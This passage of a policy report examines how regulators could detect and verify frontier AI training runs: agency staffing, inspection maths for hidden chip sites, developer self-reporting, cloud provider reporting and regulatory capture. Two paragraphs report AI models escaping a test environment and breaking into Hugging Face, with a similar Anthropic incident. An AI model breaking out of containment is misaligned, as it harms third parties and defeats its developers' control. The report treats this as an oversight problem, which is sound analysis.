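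- The president's budget request for 2027 has $27 million for CAISI.
- A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, which would establish CAISI in law, provides $20 million a year. Obernolte told a hearing in July 2026 that the real need was closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He had earlier proposed that amount in an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.
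- IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's AI plan.
- The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million for setting up, and 80 to 150 technical staff.

By the same arithmetic, $100 million would pay for about 220 people. But these proposals are mainly for testing finished models and advising the government about them. IFP sets aside $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and following the field, and its plan includes no inspections of data centers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the White House study whether the government needs new powers to oversee computing. Without such powers, a CAISI six times larger would know little more about who is training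 models, though it would know far more about how they behave.

BIS is far bigger. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. BIS spent most of the recent increases on controls against Russia and on a new office for the security of communications technology. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted a bureau-wide one in 2016. The Commerce Department, its parent, agreed to produce a plan, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not intend to respond further.

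It is harder to say how many people BIS has lost since then. The figure of roughly 20% in circulation covers the whole Commerce Department. It comes from a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), in which she asked the bureau how many of its own employees had left. The opening of Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reports attrition at BIS but gives no number.

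The bureau's average time to process an export licence rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, and it processed 20% fewer applications in 2025 than its average for 2019 to 2023. A loss of staff would explain this slowdown. But Warren's letter also cites reports that the head of the bureau was holding up applications to review the documents personally, which would explain it too.

BIS asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) lists the enforcement posts in the request: 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, 40 officers abroad and 38 specialised engineers. The engineers, who make up 9% of these posts, would help decide export licences and testify in criminal cases. A developer that buys chips in the United States and uses them there exports nothing, so BIS would have little reason to investigate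 it.

### Britain changed the terms

AISI began in 2023 and had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical. Transformer offers several explanations for the difference from the AI Office in Brussels. AISI could pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its founders also kept it free of much of the ordinary bureaucracy. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

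| Body | Staff | Money | Technical staff on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 (mid-2026) | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) | About 20 to 40, or 14–29% |
| CAISI | About 33, estimated from its budget | $15 million (2026) | About 28 to 30, or 85–90% |
| BIS | 585 funded positions (2024) | $450 million requested for 2027 | Probably few; the request adds 38 engineers for export work |
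| UK AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | £100 million at the start | About 90, or 36% |

Nobody can tell from one case which of the British terms mattered most, and it may also have helped that AI researchers already live in London. Uuk also raised the possibility that many AISI staff can concentrate on advanced models because they do not work for a regulator. That may attract researchers, but it also means AISI has never had to catch a developer breaking a rule. The British case does show that a government can hire dozens of technical people within about two years. Brussels could copy some of the terms, but it would have to change its rules on pay and citizenship.

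### How many inspectors would a search need?

Finding hidden chips is a different job from interpreting a training run. It can take a lot of people, and Parshall's figures allow a rough estimate of how many.

Suppose a developer spreads a run of 10^26 FLOP over 131 sites, each with 16 H100 chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States use enough electricity to hide such a site. If inspectors visit k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one of the n hidden sites among N possible hosts is

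P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

Each visit has a chance of 1 in 1,794. To reach 95%, the inspectors need

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 131/235,000) ≈ 5,370 visits.

The formula allows repeat visits to the same place. Without repeats, about 5,300 visits are enough, or 2,649 a year over the two years in which Parshall wants to catch the run.

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Assume it has 750 inspectors, which is close to its federal staffing in recent years. Each then makes 40 visits a year, and the search would need

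2,649 / 40 ≈ 66 inspectors.

This estimate assumes that every visit finds any chips that are there. If inspectors missed half of them, the search would need about 130 people. In Parshall's worst case, where small sites can hide inside much larger hosts, it would need 6,748 visits a year, or about 170 inspectors. The assumed pace of inspections could also be wrong. An OSHA inspector may spend weeks on one accident, while a search for two servers and their cooling might take an afternoon in a shop and several days on a hospital campus. But random visits are the least efficient way to search, and meter data or a tip would improve the odds of finding the chips.

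The 95% target is also a choice. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational developer cheats only if

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty).

A 95% chance of being caught deters any developer whose gain is less than 19 times the penalty. If the gain and the penalty were equal, a 50% chance would be enough, and 16 inspectors could provide it.

The size of the run changes the result in a way that favours the regulator:

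| Run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Visits a year for 95% | Inspectors at 40 visits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 603 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 66 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 7 |

A larger run has to be hidden across more sites, and inspectors need to find only one of them. The hardest run to catch this way is the smallest, at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is about a fiftieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. A developer hiding a run at today's frontier would need hundreds of cooperative landlords, as well as technicians, since Parshall expects each site to require about one repair visit a year.

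The government could afford the 66 inspectors. Even at the $350,000 that IFP allows for a typical technical employee, they would cost about $23 million a year, which is more than CAISI's whole budget but only 5% of what BIS requested. The 290 agents that BIS wants could make 11,600 visits a year at 40 each. Inspectors would not need to know much about AI, because they would only have to recognise a rack of servers where a business had no reason to keep one. But no US agency is responsible for searching ordinary businesses for undeclared AI chips, and any agency given that job would need legal authority to enter the premises.

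### At a known site, the shortage is of skill

A regulator needs no such search for a single frontier-scale site. It also has few developers to supervise, five to ten in the United States by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count. If it assigned four specialists to each, an arbitrary but fairly generous number, it would need 20 to 40 people. The AI Office's safety unit and CAISI are each about that size already.

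The agencies' existing staff already have other duties, so they could not simply switch to this work. More importantly, the agencies would need an unusual kind of specialist. A site's owner might say that the site is only serving users or running many small experiments. To test that claim, an official has to know how a large run is organised across thousands of chips, what its saved copies of the model and its network traffic look like, and which of the developer's explanations are plausible. Most people who know this learned it by working for a developer. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that regulators need people who understand "the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment" even to design the rules.

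Adding posts would therefore help less than one might expect from the headline numbers. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality would be very small even if the AI Office could hire more of them. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, similarly told Congress that CAISI has difficulty hiring because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. The AI Office's vacancies fit this explanation, because the Commission took a long time to fill posts it had already created and advertised. Britain's experience suggests that the scarcity results partly from the terms governments offer, so they have some control over it.

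Staff shortages are also blamed for failures that have other causes. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarizing New York Times reporting, described enforcement in this case as murky because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. It also noted that the safety unit had only about 40 people, but doubling the unit would not have settled whether the Act covered the breach.

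GAO found a different problem at BIS. Officials from the Defense, Energy and State Departments help to review export licences, but they did not have ready access to all the relevant information, which BIS keeps in several classified and unclassified systems. A regulator trying to combine chip records with power records could easily have the same problem, and hiring more experts would not solve it.

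### What AI tools and borrowed experts can do

AI tools could take over much of the reading. A large training run produces far more logs than four people can read, and a national search would produce long lists of permits and meter readings that someone has to match with declared sites. Software can do this sorting cheaply. It could also help a generalist official understand an unfamiliar log file, so an agency would need fewer specialists for routine checks.

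An agency that relied on such tools would depend on the quality of its data, since a tool given altered logs will base its report on them. It might also depend on the companies it supervises, because they make the strongest models. To use one, an official would have to send a developer's confidential records to that developer's system or a competitor's. The agency could avoid this by running a model on its own hardware. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a secure government cluster for testing frontier models would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. Such a cluster could probably run these tools too.

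An agency also needs staff who can check the results its AI tools produce. If the Commission fines a developer because software classified a cluster's activity as training, the developer will challenge the finding, and an official will have to explain it. BIS wants some of its new engineers to serve as technical witnesses for a similar reason. AI tools can let five experts do the work of twenty, but an agency with no experts could not tell when the tools were wrong.

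Outside experts can supply the judgment that tools lack. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists and can appoint its members to evaluate models. The panel is larger than the safety unit, but not all its members were chosen for their knowledge of computing clusters. Christoph warns that independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. Two or three good people might be enough for a single difficult case, but it is harder to supervise several developers continuously with people who have other jobs.

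American agencies can borrow staff from each other and, through an exchange programme, from universities and other outside bodies. IFP calls these measures piecemeal and thinks they would not be enough even for a minimal version of CAISI. Lenders can also recall their staff when they need them. IFP and the Federation of American Scientists both support a foundation that could raise outside money for CAISI's parent agency. IFP expects the foundation to accept contributions from industry and to pay for fellowships, among other things. Some of CAISI's expertise would then depend on money from an industry that includes the firms it tests.

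Kratsios wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". Short stays bring in people with recent knowledge of how developers work, which is useful because methods change every year. But a specialist may need months to learn how one company organises its clusters, and then takes that knowledge along when leaving, quite possibly to a developer. The AI Office will have the same problem with its new recruits, since all of the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027 are temporary.

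## How much does the regulator know only because firms tell it?

Even an official who can read a training log needs someone to provide it. Power records may show that a building is busy, but nearly everything an agency knows about the model inside comes from the company training it. This information is a *self-report*. A *third-party report* comes from someone else, such as a utility, cloud provider or chip seller, and is usually harder to fake. Nils Rauer of the law firm Pinsent Masons has said that under the EU's rules for online platforms, the Commission relies on companies to disclose what it can't otherwise see.

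The EU's AI rules work in much the same way. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list the documents that developers write themselves and upload to the AI Office, including notices of large models, reports of serious incidents and safety frameworks.

### Europe asks for a number before training ends

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers book their computing in advance, so the European Commission (2025) expects them to estimate the total before a large run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then. A developer that follows this guidance would therefore give notice around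 the start of training, months before release.

The notice can be very short. Under the guidelines, developers should give the estimated computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how they arrived at it. The guidelines don't list the site, the number of chips or the electricity used, which an official could compare with a permit or a meter. Developers must keep a record of the computing and energy they used, but they hand it over only on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

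If the AI Office did ask, it could roughly check the answer. Based on the earlier figures for H100 chips, a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 13 GWh. But if the run took place in Indiana, the Commission could not order the local utility to confirm the figure.

When a developer stays silent, the Commission can still classify the model once it "becomes aware" of it. The Commission can easily learn of a model on public sale, but to learn of an unreleased one it would probably need a leak, a news report or a message through the whistleblower channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

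Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to act on its own initiative. It can demand documents, evaluate a model (with access to its source code) and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the same 3% ceiling to those offences.

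The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). This was a firmer start than the office had signalled, since the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the office preferred to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

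One case shows how much difference the power to request information can make. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and a similar incident involved an Anthropic model, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models can't escape. The office had enough expertise to see that the first answers were incomplete, but the new ones will come from the same two companies.

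### A model that never goes on sale

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins when its main training run starts, which suggests that the risk duties cover training as well as release. But those duties fall on "providers", and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. The exemption for testing before release also covers research and development. A developer that intends to keep its model for its own staff can therefore argue that it has no duty to notify, although one that intends to sell in Europe has a clear reason to notify early.

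*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open legal question whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. The question matters because companies use their models internally before they sell them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and a developer could use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The Commission's FAQ counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model used only to run experiments might fall outside that definition.

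A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, a term the Act leaves undefined. Pistillo suggests borrowing from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model trained to study one kind of fault, but not a huge run meant to improve the company's products. Pistillo concedes that size is an imperfect guide, since some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Officials would also struggle to establish a model's purpose from outside, because they would learn it mainly from the developer.

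### American duties mostly begin at release

The United States briefly required companies to report more about training than Europe does. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports on planned and ongoing training above 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of very large clusters. Officials could have compared those locations with permits and power records, which they cannot do with the number in the EU notice. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

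The voluntary framework that replaced it is about finished or nearly finished models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) sets out the procedure in Trump's order of June 2026:

1. A developer approaches the government about a model it is building.
2. The National Security Agency (NSA) measures the model's hacking ability against classified benchmarks and decides whether the framework covers it.
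3. If it does, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners".

The NSA can test the model directly, so it depends less on the developer's description. But a test shows what a model can do, and very little about where the developer trained it or how much computing power it used. The government also sees only the models that developers bring to it. One of the central complaints in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) is that the criteria for coverage are secret, so a developer can't tell during training whether its model will qualify. De Mooy thinks companies take part because they have probably calculated that refusing would be worse for them. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave them grounds to think so.

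Two states have binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. SB 53 therefore covers some models that nobody outside the company has seen, while it is uncertain whether the EU's rules do. But the company assesses its own risks and writes the summary, and the law does not require it to announce a training run.

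New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives firms only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

In Congress, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the NSA compulsory access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, so this duty, too, would depend on a planned release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that developers could then release a model whatever the NSA found.

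| Rule | Who starts the exchange | When | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | Developer | Within two weeks of knowing the run will pass 10^25 FLOP | Little, unless the AI Office asks for more |
| EU request for information | AI Office | At any time since August 2026 | The office can evaluate the model |
| US order of 2023, now revoked | Developer or cluster owner | Before and during training | Officials could compare cluster locations with permits |
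| US framework of 2026 | Developer, by choice | Up to 30 days before sharing the model | The NSA tests the model |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | At release, after incidents, and quarterly for internal use | Anyone can read the published reports, but not the quarterly summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | At release and after incidents, from January 2027 | A new state office will oversee developers |

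### When silence pays

Whether a firm obeys these rules depends partly on what it could gain by keeping quiet. The rule that Parshall applies to hidden chips works here too. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the chance of being caught, silence is worth (1 − p) × G − p × F on average, so reporting is the better choice when

p > G / (G + F)

Take a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, whose largest possible EU fine is €600 million. If silence would earn it €1 billion, the chance of being caught has to exceed

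1,000 / (1,000 + 600) = 62.5%

Because the fine grows with turnover, the same €1 billion temptation affects firms very differently. (The table treats euros and dollars as equal and counts a single violation.)

| Firm and law | Largest fine | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| EU, a firm the size of Alphabet | €9 billion | 10% |
| EU, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 62.5% |
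| EU, turnover under €500 million | €15 million | 98.5% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 99.7% |
| California | $1 million | 99.9% |

A well-funded new company with hardly any sales is therefore the hardest to deter. The state fines would do almost nothing to deter it from seeking a gain of this size, although a prosecutor might be able to raise the total by counting many violations.

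Using invented figures, the four-step chain at the start had a 19% chance of ending in action. At that probability, the fine would have to be about €4.3 billion to deter the firm. If fines are capped at 3% of turnover, only a firm with a turnover of more than €140 billion could be fined that much.

The formula also assumes that a firm loses its gain when it is caught. That may be wrong for AI, because a developer could finish the model, pay the fine and keep both the model and its lead over competitors. Silence would then be worth G − p × F. With a gain of €1 billion and a fine of €600 million, the firm would be €400 million better off even if it were certain to be caught. The AI Office's power to take a model off the market would then matter more than its power to fine.

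A billion euros is a high estimate of what a developer would gain by withholding a notice, though. Sending one costs almost nothing, and a developer that plans to release its model in Europe will have to meet the Act's other duties anyway. If withholding the notice gained the developer only €10 million, a 1.6% chance of the same €600 million fine would be enough to deter it. So most developers will probably report ordinary runs honestly. Regulators have more reason to worry about unusual runs where a report would bring a long delay or a ban, and developers' reports are least reliable for those runs.

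### Two experiments on who does the reporting

The best evidence on self-reports comes from Danish income tax. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues worked with the tax authority on a sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters warning of an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

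Taxpayers left out about 42% of the income that only they reported, but only about 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had already reported. Audits and warning letters raised self-reported income in the next year but had almost no effect on income that third parties reported, because there was little evasion to deter. The source of the information explained evasion much better than a person's age, sex or other social characteristics did, which counts against the explanation that people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, are simply less honest.

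The 42% figure doesn't transfer to AI, because a handful of developers under constant press attention are unlike thousands of small businesses, and an entire training run is harder to leave off a form than a few cash payments. The contrast between the two figures is more useful, because a firm has little reason to lie about something the regulator will also hear from someone else.

Hiring an outside auditor doesn't necessarily provide that second source. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants had to have yearly pollution audits, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other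 engineers repeated a sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and their plants later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat readings caused most of the improvement.

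Several AI proposals also depend on outside auditors. De Mooy mentions a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require independent audits of frontier systems. If developers choose and pay the auditors, the audits could recreate the old Gujarat system. By contrast, the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office appoint the experts for a formal evaluation.

### When the manufacturer certifies its own product

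The United States has gone further in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises manufacturers' own employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of about 45 people, roughly the size of the AI Office's safety unit, oversaw them.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how relying on firms for information can go wrong. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' input. During development, it made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group left MCAS out of its report, so manuals and training materials omitted it too. The software contributed to two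 crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

A House of Representatives investigation (2020) found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that they told the agency.

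The FAA knew that MCAS existed and had engineers who could have understood the later version, but it was missing a fact that only the manufacturer had. A lack of expertise therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. An AI regulator could be in the same position if a developer reported a model's early safety tests and left out a worse result from later in training.

Delegation is defensible, since the FAA had used it for decades while flying became much safer, and the agency could hardly employ enough engineers to check every component itself. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical software and gave the FAA more control over the employees who act for it. AI companies have proposed a related arrangement, a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding reports that the Treasury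 secretary, Scott Bessent, has discussed the idea with the industry. Such a body could attract experts whom a government can't afford, but someone outside the industry would need to check what its members told it.

### Could cloud providers do the reporting?

For developers that rent their chips, the cloud provider is the closest equivalent to the Danish employer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers identify customers who use very large amounts of computing, find out who owns them, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Banks already follow similar rules to combat money laundering.

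A provider has most of the necessary data because it bills by the chip-hour. At the speed Parshall assumes, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 35 million H100 chip-hours. No provider could overlook an order of that size, and the provider can calculate the total compute without looking at the customer's data. The banking equivalent of this scheme cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. This scheme would cost much less because only a few providers and customers would be large enough to fall under it.

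The provider would have more trouble telling what the chips are doing. Egan and Heim acknowledge that it can collect a customer's statement of purpose but may struggle to verify it. Some providers sell "confidential" services that prevent them from seeing a customer's work. They could still look at how the customer has asked them to connect the chips, which tends to differ between training and serving users. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators also inspect the providers' usage logs and system settings, and that the chips report large workloads.

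Customers could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a training run across several accounts or providers. Bank customers did the same when the law made banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress eventually made such splitting a crime. Cloud providers could catch it by comparing records, but Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. A regulator that received every provider's reports could compare them itself.

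Few banks complied with the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Third parties therefore also need a reason to report. Cloud providers may need a stronger one than banks did, because a frontier developer can be among their largest customers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in developers that rent computing power from them. A cloud provider could lose much more by reporting such a developer than a Danish employer could gain by hiding one worker's wages.

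The scheme would also miss developers that own their hardware. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centers, so a report from Google's cloud business about Google's AI lab would be another self-report. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might keep similar records but leave the details to further research. Customer checks would therefore work best for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power.

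The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, a bill in Warner's package, would require operators of data centers with a power demand of 25 MW or more to report their electricity and water use every year, including whether they generate power behind the meter. The government would publish the results. Operators would also have to file estimates for new sites 180 days before opening. In proportion to the 237 MW run described earlier, 25 MW of H100s could complete about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so the bill would cover single sites capable of runs at California's threshold.

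The operator would still report on itself, but utilities and neighbours could compare the published figures with what they know. The bill would also override confidentiality agreements that block the required disclosures. A knowingly false report could cost up to $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million over a year, far more than California's maximum for one violation.

But the disclosures would not cover what the computers are used for. A separate tax provision would come closer, because it would deny a tax break to "AI data centers" without a green-building certificate. A site would count as an AI data center if at least 20% of it were used for AI, so owners would have a financial reason to report less than 20%. The bill doesn't define how to measure that share. If a state chooses not to collect the penalties for false reports, the bill names no federal agency to do so. King & Spalding considers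 the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

### What only the developer can tell

An official could not learn from power records or cloud bills what data went into a model, whether it failed a safety test or what its developer plans to do with it. Without reports from developers, the agency would have to be present throughout the training run to find out.

Large companies also have reasons besides the fine to be truthful. A listed company that lies to a regulator may also be deceiving its shareholders, who can sue. Hundreds of employees may know about a frontier run, and any of them could talk. Suppose a scandal would cost the €20 billion firm another €5 billion in lost business. A chance of being caught of about 15% would then be enough to deter it, down from 62.5%.

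Boeing also had all of this to lose. Its settlement came to more than $2.5 billion, and the grounding of the 737 MAX cost it many times the $243.6 million criminal fine. But the people who decide what to tell a regulator may be thinking about a deadline, and may not expect a disaster that would expose them. A company's size therefore offers some reassurance that it won't tell a lie its board would have to approve, but less that a few employees won't leave something out.

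Regulators can also reward firms for reporting their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that, without weakening deterrence, a state can charge violators who confess roughly the average fine they would expect if they stayed silent. A firm with a 20% chance of a €600 million fine would pay about €120 million if it came forward, and inspectors could concentrate on firms that had not.

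A report is most valuable when it contains claims an outsider could disprove. The EU could improve its notice by asking for the site, the dates, the number of chips and the expected electricity use as well as the FLOP estimate. This would take little extra work, since developers already need most of these figures to plan a run. The AI Office could then check the developer's answers against satellite images, a cloud provider's invoice or, inside the EU, a utility's readings, though it would still depend on the developer to learn what the model can do.

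## How does regulatory capture work, and would it dull detection?

An official who notices that a developer's report doesn't match a cloud provider's invoice can still fail to investigate. One possible reason is regulatory capture. Economists explain capture mainly by what officials and politicians stand to gain. Legal scholars have added that officials can adopt an industry's outlook without gaining anything. Both explanations are plausible for AI, but the two main studies of capture in AI policy did not measure missed violations, so the best evidence comes from bank supervision.

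### Who cares enough to influence an agency

The economic theory goes back to 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. One example was the American quota on imported oil, which raised prices by $5 billion a year or more. That was about $25 a person, too little to make most voters study oil policy, while the companies that shared the gains had a strong reason to fight for them. Stigler also pointed out that if a politician refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone else.

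Many of the favours were protection from competitors. In the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station. If it served two or more, and so competed with the trains, the limit was 7,000 pounds.

An AI regulator captured in this way might still look for hidden training. Established developers might welcome a licence that newcomers struggle to get, and they would be glad for the agency to hunt for unlicensed rivals. The agency would then watch outsiders closely and pay less attention to the firms that helped write its rules, even though those firms are the most likely to train a frontier model.

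Stigler's evidence was mixed. The truck limits fitted the theory fairly well, but he conceded that the results of a test on the licensing of eleven occupations were "not robust". ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The theory is also better at explaining why industries get favourable laws than at explaining what happens when an inspector finds something.

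### The price of silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) models that second problem with a firm, an agency and Congress. Congress has no time to study the firm, so it depends on the agency, which sometimes finds proof of something the firm would rather hide, and does so more or less often depending on the agency's budget. The agency can't forge proof, but it can hide what it has and claim that its search found nothing. In the original model the firm is hiding how cheaply it can produce. It could equally be hiding a training run, and an official who kept quiet about the run would look the same as one who had searched and found nothing.

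The condition for honesty takes only a few steps to derive:

1. Let G be the firm's gain if the official keeps quiet. The firm will spend at most G to get it.
2. Some of that money goes to waste, because bribes are risky and an official may not value favours at their full cost. Each euro of benefit to the official costs the firm 1 + λ euros.
3. The official can therefore receive at most G / (1 + λ).
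4. Let B be how much more the official's employer rewards an honest report than a claim to have found nothing. The firm can't afford to buy silence when

B ≥ G / (1 + λ)

Suppose hiding a run is worth €10 million to a developer, and giving the official €1 of benefit costs the developer €5, so λ is 4. The developer can offer the official up to €2 million of benefit, so the reward for an honest report must be worth at least that much. If hiding the run is worth €1 billion, the required reward rises to €200 million, which no civil service will pay. Most officials would refuse the offer anyway. The model treats a strong sense of public duty as a very high λ, which brings the required reward close to zero.

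A government can raise B, for example by promoting people who find violations, or raise λ by punishing bribery. Laffont and Tirole's main result is that, in their model, the best response to the threat of capture is to reduce G, what the firm has at stake, even if this sacrifices some efficiency. A developer has much more at stake when the regulator can ban or delay a training run than when the developer only has to notify the regulator, so stricter rules put more pressure on the officials who enforce them.

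Showing the evidence to more people also helps, although the model has only one agency. If five people in separate offices hold the same evidence and any of them could report it, the developer has to keep all five quiet. Its €2 million comes to only €400,000 each, so a smaller reward is enough to keep them honest. Nondisclosure agreements like those in Louisiana have the opposite effect, because they reduce the number of people who can speak.

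Opposing interests also don't always balance each other. In one version of the model, a polluting firm and its environmentalist neighbours both gain when Congress stays uninformed, because the firm makes more money and its lower output means less smoke for the neighbours. A developer, its landlord and a town that wants the tax revenue could likewise all prefer that nobody looked closely.

### A job as the reward

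Laffont and Tirole considered cash bribes uncommon and the hope of a later industry job more pervasive. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who took "too strong a hand" with contractors might spoil the chance of a second career. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) suggests that a firm might prefer jobs to bribes because bribes are secret, while current officials can see the firm hire a former regulator and learn that it rewards leniency.

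The pay gap in AI makes it a serious possibility that officials would keep quiet in the hope of an industry job. Take an official who earns €100,000 a year and could earn €1 million at a developer. Over three years, the move is worth €2.7 million. The developer might hire a good engineer anyway, so most of that isn't a reward for silence. But if keeping quiet raised the chance of an offer from 30% to 50%, it would be worth a fifth of the sum, or €540,000 on average. Hiring the official would also cost the developer much less than a bribe, because it would get an engineer's work in return.

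The hope of a job in industry can make an official lenient towards firms, but it can also make the official work harder, because asking difficult questions is a good way to show skill. Research on other agencies has found both effects. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the prospect of private work seemed on the whole to make them enforce the law more aggressively.

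The difference may come from what the employers want. A law firm wants a formidable lawyer, while a company with pending patents benefits directly from a lenient examiner. AI developers would hire an engineer to run computing clusters mainly for skill, but they might hire a policy manager for goodwill at the agency.

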